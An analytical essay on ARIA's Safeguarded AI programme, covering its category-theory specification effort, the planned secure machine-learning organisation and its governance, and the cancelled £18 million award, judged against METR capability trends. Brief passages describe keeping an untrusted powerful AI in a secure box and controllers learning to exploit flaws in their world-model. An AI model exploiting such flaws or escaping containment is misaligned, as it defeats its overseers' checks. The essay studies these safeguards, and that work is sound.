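Matteo Capucci, an independent researcher who led one of the active projects, gave a favourable account in August 2025, replying to Baez's post about a meeting in Bristol that week of about 50 theorists and software engineers from the programme. Capucci described the work as the next generation of control theory and thought it far more likely than chatbots to do good. His example was also the grid. Human experts still do most of the balancing, and he thought much of the shift to clean energy depended on doing it well.

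Capucci described the theorists as largely combining existing methods, such as probabilistic languages, program verification and ways of building large systems from small ones. He thought the novelty lay mostly in doing all of this at once. That supports Dalrymple's decision to reward teams for using each other's results, since a programme of this kind gains more from connecting results than from another isolated theorem. But Capucci had an interest in the programme's success, and he wrote about its purpose, not about how ARIA ran it.

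Baez had chosen not to take part in the programme. He agreed that it was safer for category theorists to work on safeguards than on making AI more powerful, and he was glad that ARIA was paying for work on safeguards. But he pointed out that they could also avoid AI altogether, and he preferred to apply his mathematics to things like the spread of disease. Even so, the mathematics he had developed there inspired one of the programme's main theories. Capucci replied that category theorists work too abstractly to rule out harmful uses, so they should encourage good ones and be politically active.

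Baez had raised a more practical concern in *Category Theorists in AI* (February 2025). He described how the start-up Symbolica hired category theorists and then fired some of them after a disagreement over its direction. He concluded that someone who uses another person's good idea to raise money may then be able to dismiss that person. ARIA's theorists were also vulnerable to a change of plan, though the consequences were milder. Baez described the teams that left the main project as free to pursue their own interests, and when the programme changed directors in 2026, ARIA said that tooling contracts and funding would stay the same.

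### Can many theorists write one specification?

The theory group had to deliver a single definition that programmers could implement. Most academics build their reputations by developing their own formalism, and a shared language requires many of them to give theirs up, or at least translate it into someone else's. Translating directly between the formalisms of 22 projects would mean connecting 231 pairs. A common framework needs only 22 connections, but whoever writes it has to understand all the formalisms.

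This job fell to David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK. His framework, the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), is a general account of how to build systems out of smaller parts. It was prominent by February 2025, when the slides *Category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025) placed it at the centre of "our approach", although David Corfield led a different project. Dalrymple had left the lead author role open until the second phase because he expected the best candidate to stand out during the first. The loose arrangement seems to have worked in this respect, because competing small projects produced a candidate for the common framework within months of the first awards.

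It did not produce the specification itself. According to Baez, Myers was originally supposed to integrate the formalisms of all the teams, which would have been a huge job. The new plan had three parts:

- the "categorical core", software for programming directly with ideas from category theory;
- DOTS;
- a set of example applications, including the Petri nets.

Myers, Sophie Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to explain how it all fitted together in a document of about 300 pages, due in September 2026.

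Dalrymple had planned some narrowing as early as April 2024, when he said that the theory work would turn from exploration to a single solution in its second phase, due to begin in September 2025. But he had expected the other teams to keep working towards that solution. By November he had evidently decided that a few authors could finish on time but the full group could not, so he kept the September 2026 deadline and gave up some of the breadth.

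I would have been surprised by any other outcome.

For the first year, the theory group had no lead author to decide which definition went into the document when two teams disagreed. A large group can find good ideas and expose weak ones, but someone has to make those decisions. The relational model, the precedent Dalrymple hoped to match, began as one researcher's proposal, and other people later built the query languages and databases around it.

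The language may cover fewer kinds of model under the narrower plan. Dalrymple had wanted it to cover most of about two dozen, and several teams outside the core had been hired for their knowledge of particular kinds. Their methods can be added later if they fit into DOTS; otherwise, the programme will have paid for a good deal of sound mathematics that its software cannot use.

The group's published work includes *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, in which Myers and Libkind set out the framework, and *SDCPNs*, Ink & Switch's notebook of the programme's results. The notebook builds up an extended kind of Petri net one feature at a time and applies it to an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory. It also introduces alifib, an experimental programming language and proof assistant whose programs are diagrams. The three examples are realistic and varied,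 but they all use the same kind of model, so they do not test whether the language can join different kinds.

*Alignment with Awakening*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Dalrymple after he stepped down as director, describes the theory as a thesis of hundreds of pages. In August 2026, a month before the deadline, ARIA's page still listed the joint definition as an intended output.

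## The plan for a single machine-learning organisation

Dalrymple wanted a single organisation to do the machine-learning work and keep most of its results secret, whereas the theory work was divided among 22 small projects that published freely. He set aside £18 million for the organisation, the largest award in the programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024), an intermediate version of the thesis, had still left the area's structure open.

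He had two reasons. The research objectives depended on each other, and the results would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Four objectives on one power grid

Dalrymple expected the organisation to take a copy of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models in existence, and train it further in several ways at once, rather than train a large model from scratch. In the April 2025 call he set four objectives for this work. The power grid is used here as an example of what each would have involved.

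The objective he called world-modelling was to build AI that turns engineers' knowledge into mathematics. Suppose a new offshore wind farm connects to the grid. An AI assistant would read the technical documents and weather records, then propose equations for the farm's output and probabilities for different wind speeds. An engineer might send the draft back because it treated the new farm as independent of its neighbours, although one storm can shut them all down. The finished model had to agree with current science and predict the effect of any relevant intervention, such as how discharging a particular battery at six in the evening would change the load on each line. The assistant would also help write the specification, which would cover good performance as well as safety.

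Calculating with such a model is hard. A grid with 100 lines, each either working or broken, has 2^100 possible combinations, more than 10^30, which is too many for any computer to go through one by one. Dalrymple suggested two shortcuts under the heading of coherent reasoning. One was amortised inference, in which a neural network is trained to estimate the model's probabilities. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and each later answer needs little. The other was to keep an exact search algorithm and use a neural network to guide where it looks first.

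Either way, the answers must be consistent with each other. Suppose the chance of a storm tomorrow is 10%, and a certain line overloads with probability 2% in a storm and 0.1% otherwise. The overall chance of an overload must be 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.29%. A language model that answers each question separately might give 1% for the overall chance, and an error like that in the middle of a safety calculation would make the result worthless.

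Safety verification starts with one proposed plan and puts an upper limit on the probability that it breaks the specification. Suppose the permitted risk of a blackout is 1 in 10,000, and the controller proposes shutting down a gas plant for two hours on a windy night. If the verifier can show that the risk is at most 1 in 20,000, the plan goes ahead. If the best limit it can establish is 1 in 4,000, it rejects the plan, even though the true risk may be much lower. A weak verifier is therefore safe but wasteful, because it rejects plans that would have saved fuel. Dalrymple left the method open. A language model could search for a proof, learning from failed attempts, and pass it to a checker. Alternatively, a neural network could estimate the probability, with only the asymptotic guarantee he had allowed in the 2024 revision.

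The last objective, policy training, would produce the controller. (In machine learning, a "policy" is a rule that decides what to do in each situation.) The controller had to perform well and have a safety guarantee over a finite period. The length of that period matters because a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 per day allows a risk of up to 3.65% over a year. To keep the risk for the whole year below 1 in 10,000, the daily limit would have to be about 1 in 3.65 million.

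The objectives depended on each other. The controller needs the verifier's results to learn, the verifier has to reason about the world-model, and the world-model may need the reasoning tools to keep it consistent. Work on the controller would also lead to corrections in the world-model, because training rewards a controller for whatever scores well in the model, including behaviour that exploits its mistakes. If the assistant had left recharging time out of the model, the controller would learn to rely on batteries that are always full, and somebody would have to fix the model. A group that shares an office and a codebase can do that in an afternoon, while five organisations with separate contracts might need a quarterly meeting.

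The risk of misuse was the reason for putting the machine-learning work in a single organisation. The interdependence of the work was a good argument for close cooperation, but it didn't by itself require a single organisation. The theory teams' work was also interdependent, and Dalrymple had spread it over many groups.

### A board that could refuse

Because the same AI could serve a malicious user equally well, Dalrymple wanted the organisation to review every release of its work, including releases to the programme's own applications teams. He listed four kinds of release: publications, access through an online interface, commercial licences and the trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

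These releases differ in how easily the organisation could undo them. It could cut off an online customer the day it discovered misuse, and it could end a licence with some legal effort, but it could never take back a published paper or a set of released weights. Dalrymple gave the release decisions to a diverse board whose sole mission was to make sure they served humanity at large.

This safeguard would have been much weaker with several organisations. If five boards hold the same dangerous method and four decide to keep it secret, the fifth can still publish it. The risk of theft also rises with the number of sites. If each site had a 5% chance of having its weights stolen during the programme, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft across five sites would be about 23%.

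With a single organisation, nobody else in the programme would have been working on the same problem. ARIA would have had no rival results to compare and no second team to carry on if the first failed. Dalrymple tried to get some variety inside the organisation instead, by asking applicants to list many research directions and to expect to drop most of them.

### From expressions of interest to the main award

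The search began with ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024), published that August. ARIA wanted to hear from individuals who might join a founding team, and from AI companies, infrastructure companies and others that might set up an affiliate. It offered to introduce suitable people to each other. ARIA planned to open the first phase of funding later that year, but did not publish the call until April 2025.

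In the meantime ARIA had relaxed its terms and tightened them again. The August document described a non-profit organisation that would find other funding before the programme ended, with a board whose "sole" mission was the public interest. A later, undated version, ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, gave the £18 million figure for the first time, dropped the word "non-profit" and the line about other funding, and changed the board's "sole" mission to its "key" one. By April 2025 the organisation was again a non-profit whose board had the public interest as its only mission, and the line about other funding had become a fixed minimum. ARIA did not explain the changes. It may have considered letting a company run the work, or it may just not have wanted to put companies off so early.

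The April call offered £1 million in total to as many as five teams. Each would have one or two people working full time for three and a half months on a plan for the organisation. Dalrymple chose two phases to let more teams develop serious plans and to reduce the risk of the £18 million award. He made it fairly easy to take part by asking for only four pages in the first proposal and letting teams charge ARIA for the legal and accountancy costs of setting up an organisation, which ARIA does not normally pay. Teams could also meet Dalrymple and Bengio at least twice, for about 90 minutes each time. Those that missed the April deadline could send three pages by 17 August and, if successful, get a meeting but no money.

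He also kept the right to share the general ideas in one team's governance plan with its competitors, but not private details such as whom the team hoped to recruit. This is unusual in a competition, but it makes sense if the funder cares more about getting a well-governed organisation than about who thought of the rules.

Dalrymple opened the main competition on 25 June, with a deadline of 1 October. Anyone could enter, whether or not they had received a planning grant. Proposals could have up to 10 pages on the technical questions and up to 40 on the organisational ones. Ideally, applicants would include letters from researchers who had agreed to join if the bid succeeded. ARIA would review the proposals by 27 October and interview a shortlist in November. Dalrymple gave two dates for the result, 17 November in the timetable and December in the text. The winner would work from the beginning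 of 2026 to the end of 2027.

### The teams with planning grants

Two of the planning teams appear in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025), its published spending data for July to September. ARIA awarded £99,975 to the Manufacturing Technology Centre, an industrial research centre, on 10 July and £106,750 to Recursive Safeguarding, a small company, on 18 July. Both awards were for three months under the Safeguarded AI programme. The entries don't mention the machine-learning area, but the dates, amounts and lengths fit the planning grants.

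The third team was reportedly Conjecture, an AI company, though the evidence for this is weaker. The same data include a research payment of £25,594 to Conjecture in September, with no programme listed. No award to the company appears in those data or in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for the previous quarter. If Conjecture received a similar grant, ARIA spent only about £300,000 of its £1 million.

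The teams also had less time than Dalrymple had planned, because he had expected to sign the grants by the end of June. Counting from the award dates, the Manufacturing Technology Centre had just under 12 weeks before the October deadline and Recursive Safeguarding had just under 11, unless they began work before the paperwork was complete. In that time, one or two people had to design a research programme, a legal structure, a board and a security system, and find £3.6 million.

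Dalrymple allowed applicants to publish their answers to the governance questions, but none of the three seems to have done so. Conjecture's general approach is public. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed building "predictably boundable systems" as a simpler step towards a full solution for controlling very powerful AI. A later Conjecture page, also titled *Cognitive Emulation*, describes building AI out of components that each have a specific and predictable task, and using language models sparingly. This approach would suit the assistants that help engineers write world-models, because people have to understand the assistants' work. It is less obviously suited to the other half of Dalrymple's plan, in which a very powerful and untrusted AI searches for controllers inside a secure box.

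### The conditions

The organisation had to be a non-profit in the UK. In the April call, Dalrymple asked applicants to choose a legal form that would stop future profits from compromising the mission, and suggested several, including a charitable foundation and a community interest company. The organisation had to be in the UK partly because ARIA has a duty to benefit the country. Foreign researchers could apply if they were willing to move there.

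For-profit companies and universities could not host the work, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. Dalrymple did not go into detail, but presumably he thought that investors would press a company's directors to sell a valuable system, and that universities, which depend on publication and open buildings, would find it hard to keep secrets. Both could still take part by creating a separate non-profit. A company could lend the non-profit its name, staff and money and license technology to it, as long as the two had separate boards and legal structures. He cited the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as models for universities to follow.

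This compromise was sensible, since most of the people and models the organisation needed were in companies. It was also the weakest point in the governance, because a separate board can refuse the parent company's requests but will find it hard to do so if the parent supplies the model and pays half the staff.

Applicants needed other funders to promise at least £3.6 million, 20% of ARIA's own award, though the promises could be conditional on ARIA's decision. The money would cover non-research running costs and add to the research budget. Dalrymple wanted the organisation to become financially independent of ARIA and outlast the programme. The condition also helped to test applicants, because a charitable foundation might well back a good team when each pound it promised would bring in five from ARIA, and ARIA had reason to doubt a team that nobody would back.

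The organisation needed world-class security because a leak could not be reversed. Dalrymple referred applicants to a 2024 report on protecting model weights, written by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research institute RAND, rather than setting a technical standard. He also asked applicants which parts of their work needed the most protection.

Finally, Dalrymple asked how applicants would make features such as non-profit status as close to permanent as the law allows, and how they would prevent control of the technology from passing to others through exclusive licences, restructurings, spin-offs or successor organisations. A charity's founding documents can fix its purpose, but that alone doesn't keep the technology under its control. If the organisation gave an energy company an exclusive licence to its verifier, for example, it would still be a non-profit with the same mission and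 board, but the board would no longer decide how the verifier was used.

### Nine questions without set answers

Dalrymple admitted that ARIA did not know what the best governance would look like, and he left nine questions for applicants to answer.

The opening questions covered the mission, the legal form and the board. Applicants had to say how they would choose and replace board members, and what would motivate the members to do their job. Motivation is important because an unpaid board that meets four times a year can easily become a formality, especially when the staff know far more than it does.

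Dalrymple asked how the organisation would earn or raise money in the long run, whether anyone would receive a financial return, and when it would patent an invention, keep it secret or give it away. He also asked how it would get enough computing power without compromising its governance, since a cloud company that supplied it could gain as much influence as a shareholder.

One question dealt only with security. Others covered staff incentives, recruitment and management, including how the team would find a full-time chief executive if it did not have one. Dalrymple was willing to accept a bid without a chief executive, which shows how early in their development he expected some teams to be.

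His remaining questions were about how the organisation would work with outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, and the AI Research Resource, the country's public computing facilities for AI. He also asked how it would share safety-critical information with foreign institutes and leading AI companies, so that nobody felt pushed to race ahead. Such sharing is hard to reconcile with the demand for secrecy. An organisation can share the format of a safety certificate without revealing how its AI finds one, but a foreign partner would probably want both.

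Applicants had a little help with this from one of the six sociotechnical teams that Dalrymple funded. The team, led by Alex Petropoulos at the Centre for Future Generations, studied how AI could support the governance of organisations that carry out advanced AI research.

Applicants also had to answer five technical questions, about research directions, the use of AI to speed up the research, the division of the budget, and ways to measure progress. For the last question, they had to forecast their results while assuming that AI in general kept improving at full speed. For example, an applicant might promise to raise the share of a set of grid plans that tools could verify from 10% to 75% by the end of 2027. If ordinary AI models would reach 60% by then anyway, the award would add 15 percentage points rather than 65.

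### What £10.8 million a year would buy

With the minimum outside funding, the organisation would have had £21.6 million, or £10.8 million a year for two years. ARIA published no breakdown, so any division of this money is only an illustration, but ARIA's own spending gives a rough idea of some prices.

If each confirmed planning award paid for two full-time people for three months, the cost was between £200,000 and £214,000 per person per year, including legal advice. For office space and security, ARIA, which had 76 staff, made payments of £267,360 at a time. If each payment covered a month, that comes to about £42,000 a year per person. With 30 staff, the new organisation's budget might have looked like this:

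| Yearly cost | Assumption | £ million |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30 people at £200,000 each | 6.0 |
| Office and physical security | £42,000 per person | 1.3 |
| Cybersecurity, legal work, board and audits | A guess | 1.0 |
| Computing | Whatever remains | 2.5 |
| Total | | 10.8 |

At an assumed £2 per hour for each chip, £2.5 million would run about 140 high-end AI chips continuously for a year. That is enough to adapt an existing model of moderate size and train many controllers on a simulated grid, but far too little to train a frontier model from scratch, which Dalrymple had never planned to do.

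The result depends heavily on pay. If the average cost per person rose to £283,000, no money would be left for computing. Experienced machine-learning researchers could earn that much elsewhere, and this organisation could not offer them shares. Its secrecy rules would also have stopped them from publishing most of their work. It would have had to rely on people who believed in the mission, or on staff lent by a parent company.

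In September 2025, ARIA awarded £499,977 to Redwood Research, an American AI safety non-profit, for a six-month project in the same opportunity space. At that rate, £10.8 million a year would pay for nearly 11 such projects at once, or between two and three for each of the four objectives. The £10.8 million was a generous budget by the standards of independent AI safety research. But Redwood was already established and did not have to create a new institution with the same money. The comparison is also of little use for judging the budgets of the leading AI companies, whose biggest costs are training and running very large models.

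### Could it have worked?

There was a reasonable case that £18 million could be enough. The organisation would have started from existing models, and the programme needed success in only one narrow domain by the end of 2027. AI would do some of the research, and a team could gain staff, offices and management quickly by attaching itself to an established institution. ARIA also described the money as a way to "kickstart" the work, so it did not have to last beyond the first two years. Using public computing facilities might have reduced costs, although research is harder to keep secret on a shared machine.

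Time was a greater difficulty than money. A new organisation would have received its grant around the turn of the year, only a few months before it had to approve the software teams' requirements, and it would still have been hiring during those months. If it started with five people and grew steadily to 30 over the first year, it would have had about 47 person-years of work in total, compared with 60 for a full team from the first day. It could have spent the salary savings of about £2.5 million on computing, but that would not have made up for the lost time. It would also have needed some of those early months to build the secure environment, which had to be in place before the most sensitive research could begin.

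Getting a frontier model was another problem, because an organisation that wants to keep a powerful AI in a secure box needs the model's weights on its own machines. Ordinary online access is cheap (ARIA paid OpenAI £30,778 for a year's ChatGPT licence for its own use), but it leaves the model on the supplier's computers. The organisation would therefore have to use a freely downloadable model, which would usually be somewhat weaker, or reach a special agreement with a leading AI company. Dalrymple had invited such companies to set up affiliates. Neither of the two confirmed planning teams was an affiliate of this kind, though an AI company could still have entered the main competition directly.

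A good team could probably have used this money to produce a certified controller for part of a simulated grid. It was much less likely to also build, within two years, an exemplary institution with security good enough to protect dangerous technology and a board strong enough to withhold it. Dalrymple cared about the institution at least as much as the research, judging by the 40 pages he allowed for it. He could have made the job easier by asking an existing non-profit to do the technical work first and adding the stricter governance once there was something dangerous to protect. But a board with real powers is hardest to introduce then, when staff and funders have the most to lose from it, so he had good reason to want it from the start.

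ARIA had reserved the right to fund nobody, in case the applicants were weak. Dalrymple later told ARIA that by the autumn of 2025 he thought this the most likely outcome, mainly because he had come to expect ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities the organisation was to develop.

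## Why the machine-learning award was cancelled

ARIA abandoned the competition for the £18 million award in the autumn of 2025 without choosing a winner.

### A conversation and a call

Dalrymple described the decision in an interview that ARIA published on 28 November. He had told Ammann and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would more likely than not select no team. Rowstron replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that he could drop the selection process so late, but he quickly agreed. They then had a call with Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who told them to go ahead.

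Dalrymple did not say when this happened or when ARIA told the applicants. His phrase "so close to applications closing" could mean just before or just after the 1 October deadline. Under the published timetable, applicants were due to get their results by 17 November, 11 days before the interview appeared. On its programme page, ARIA has a short, undated notice that it cancelled the area in a "strategic pivot". No applicant seems to have commented publicly.

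Dalrymple cancelled the award over a question that applicants had to address in their proposals, so the exact timing matters. In the June call, he had told them to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did on each of the four objectives, and to forecast how much their own work would add while AI in general kept improving. If ARIA cancelled the award before 1 October, it decided without the best evidence anyone was preparing on that question. If it cancelled a few days later, it had the forecasts but may not have studied them. Either way, his reason would have applied to any team, however good.

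### The argument

Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple had expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, had also exceeded his expectations. He stressed that he was judging by the last four or five models, not a single impressive one. If this progress continued, AI companies would develop many of the abilities needed for the gatekeeper "by default", for their own reasons, and a dedicated team would add little.

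If, for example, the team had trained an AI to verify most plans for a power grid by June 2027, and commercial models could do the same by that December, ARIA would have paid £18 million for a six-month head start in a programme that ends that month. If commercial models could do it by March 2027, ARIA would have gained no head start.

Besides fast progress in the past, the conclusion requires that progress stay fast until 2027 and include the particular skills on Dalrymple's list. METR's data are good evidence that progress would continue, but much weaker evidence that it would include those skills.

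### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It introduced the method in March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed experts on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is roughly

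1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, because a task of exactly that length gives a chance of one half. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. If *k* were 1, it would succeed 75% of the time on tasks that take a person 107 minutes and 25% of the time on tasks that take 16 hours.

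A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours, and the AI is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that the AI can do whatever an employee does in an afternoon.

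Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January 2026 with more tasks and found that the doubling time was still about six and a half months over the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

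### Twenty-three months of progress

Dalrymple published the first thesis in February 2024, and the machine-learning organisation was due to open in January 2026, 23 months later. At one doubling every seven months, that is 3.3 doublings, or roughly a tenfold rise. METR's other estimates give much larger rises over the same 23 months:

| Doubling time | Models covered | Rise over 23 months |
|---|---|---|
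| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 10-fold |
| 131 days | 2023 to late 2025 | 41-fold |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 84-fold |
| 89 days | 2024 to late 2025 | Over 230-fold |

The measured rise was close to the 3.6-month figure. By METR's January 2026 estimates, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which was fairly new when Dalrymple wrote the thesis, had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, two years later, had one of 320 minutes, an 89-fold rise. Both estimates are uncertain, but comparing the top of METR's range for GPT-4 with the bottom of its range for Opus 4.5 still gives a 23-fold rise.

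Dalrymple could not have seen these figures when he made his decision. Opus 4.5 did not exist yet, and METR's estimates from its older set of tasks were 8.5 minutes for that GPT-4 and 138 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That was a 16-fold rise in 21 months, twice what doubling every seven months would have produced. The individual models of 2025 were also less surprising than the later data suggest. Starting from the 56 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, the old trend would have reached 66 minutes by the release of o3 in April (METR measured 94), 96 by GPT-5 (138) and 113 by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (122), which came out two days before the application deadline. All three models beat the trend, but the newest did so by less than 10%, and the range for GPT-5's estimate was 68 to 281 minutes.

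Other people were less surprised by the same models. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, against a historical 210. He called this somewhat faster, but not much faster, and he had seriously considered that models might reach eight hours by then. Whether AI had "beaten expectations" therefore depended a good deal on whose expectations, and Dalrymple didn't publish his in numbers.

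Later events supported him. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her software forecasts much too conservative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported a speed-up at Anthropic that began at about the time ARIA gave up on the award. METR thought AI itself had probably driven much of that gain, but had no decisive evidence.

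### Problems with the measure

The gain in ability from multiplying the time horizon by a given factor depends on the starting point. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recomputed the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started at 3.6 minutes, so much of the 89-fold rise falls in the easier range.

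But progress was just as fast beyond it. On METR's newer tasks, the time horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling about every 3.7 months.

The human times are also uncertain for long tasks. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this kind of uncertainty through the whole calculation. Systematic errors could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is reassuring for Dalrymple's argument, which depends much more on the rate of growth than on any model's exact horizon.

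It is harder to know how the trend carries over to everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected. An engineer's work on a model of a power grid is probably more like those internal tasks, with their missing context and vague goals, than like METR's, so a week-long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean AI can do a week of that work.

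### Proof search

Dalrymple's forecast was most accurate about safety verification, which aims to prove a limit on the risk of a plan or controller. Much of that work is searching for proofs, which general-purpose models have become very good at.

One test was available at about the time of the decision. *A benchmark for vericoding* covers tasks in which a model gets a formal specification and has to write a program together with a proof that the program meets it. (The name contrasts with "vibe coding", where a person describes a program loosely and hopes for the best.) *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports the following success rates for off-the-shelf models in three languages:

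| Language | Success rate | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 44.2% | GPT-5 |
| Lean | 26.8% | GPT-5 |

The differences come partly from the languages. Dafny treats numbers as ideal mathematical objects, while Verus also makes the programmer prove that a number never grows too large for the computer's memory. Models had learned Lean mainly from pure mathematics rather than from verified software. They also received the state of an unfinished Lean proof only five times per task, whereas a human user sees it constantly. Better training and tools could fix most of this. On an older Dafny test, the best score had risen from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1, and 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one model. These scores are from September 2025, and the companies have released several generations of models since.

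The models together solved only 7.6% of the Lean tasks based on NumPy, a widely used library for numerical calculation. Power grid software consists largely of numerical calculation, so in 2025 the models were weakest on the material closest to Dalrymple's example.

The strongest evidence came a year after the cancellation, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November 2026. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line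 version followed within the week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that outside computer checks had also confirmed it.

This is the split between untrusted search and simple checking that Dalrymple wanted for the gatekeeper. The companies had a good reason to develop this ability without ARIA. When a computer can mark every answer, a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from the marks, which is called reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this method. A proof checker is an unusually good marker because a model can't pass with a lucky guess. A team with £18 million would have had little chance of keeping up with the largest AI companies at this.

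Even so, mathematicians had agreed on the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before Claude tried to prove it, whereas there is no agreed statement of what a safe power grid is. Ammann also acknowledged in the May 2026 thesis that a conventional proof may not be practical when a neural network runs the grid. She suggested neural certificates instead, in which a second network is trained to serve as the evidence. This network might compute a quantity similar to the energy of a ball rolling into a bowl. If the quantity falls from every state the grid can be in, the grid must settle down. Finding such a function is a different task from writing a Lean proof, so the Riemann result is little evidence of whether general-purpose models will be good at it.

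### The other three objectives

The forecast has the least support for the world-modelling objective. A computer can check that an AI's equations for a new wind farm are consistent and fit last year's data, but it cannot tell from the equations alone whether the AI left out storms that shut down several farms at once, or whether the model will be right about an intervention nobody has tried. Reinforcement learning is harder to use here because no program can grade the answer.

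METR's newest tests included some work of this kind. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff judged the designs. Designing an evaluation is quite like writing a specification, since both require deciding what would count as a failure. None of the designs was good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models are improving. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, according to Faisal, while every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

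The gatekeeper might not need AI with good judgement, because Dalrymple had always planned for human experts to review each change to a world-model. An assistant that drafts quickly and makes some bad assumptions could still save engineers months. General-purpose models are also good at rebuilding something that already exists. Ammann gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which reproduced a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job that would have taken people between 2 and 17 weeks. Many grid companies already have simulators, and an AI could translate one into a formal language and compare the two programs' outputs. Finding out what the original simulator had left out would be harder.

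Coherent reasoning means calculating consistent probabilities from a world-model. A program can easily detect when an AI contradicts itself about the chance of a storm and the chance of an overload, so companies could train AIs to be consistent. But consistent probabilities can still all be wrong, and a program can check them against the exact answer only for small world-models. A general-purpose AI does not have to do the calculation itself, however. It can write and train a specialised network for the job, and METR's machine-learning tasks provide evidence that AI agents are getting better at that sort of engineering.

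The same is true of policy training, the objective of producing a controller with a guarantee. With a trusted world-model, a simulator can score the controller's performance and a checker can verify its certificate, which gives an AI agent plenty of feedback. But no one had shown that this works for anything as large as a national grid. For theorem proving, the reading list in Ammann's thesis cites systems from Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. For certificates and guaranteed controllers, the papers come mostly from universities, and one is by the programme's own theorists, Capucci and Myers. This suggests that in 2026 the big AI companies had not made this specialised work a priority, though a reading list is not a survey of the field.

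Dalrymple was therefore right about one objective and had a plausible case on two. His forecast about world-modelling needed evidence that METR's chart could not provide. This is consistent with his claim that "many" of the capabilities, not all, would arrive by default, but that claim does not explain why ARIA cancelled the whole award.

### Was it right to cancel everything?

AI companies may never build some of the specialised parts, because few customers want a certified controller for a power grid. Dalrymple's partial answer in the interview was that the companies are always looking for difficult new training tasks, which ARIA could supply as open tools and worked examples. He pointed out that a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than an ordinary set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This would make the work easier for the companies, but they would still have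 to choose to train on grid problems rather than other tasks.

ARIA moved the whole sum to the tooling area, but it could have kept a smaller award for the parts that companies were likely to neglect. At the rate it paid Redwood Research, about £500,000 for six months, a quarter of the money would have funded two teams for two years, one on world-models and one on certified controllers. Dalrymple had wanted one laboratory to pursue all the objectives, partly because they depended on each other. Separate teams would have had less need to share a laboratory once commercial models could do much of the proof search. Dalrymple may have considered a smaller award, but he did not mention one in the interview.

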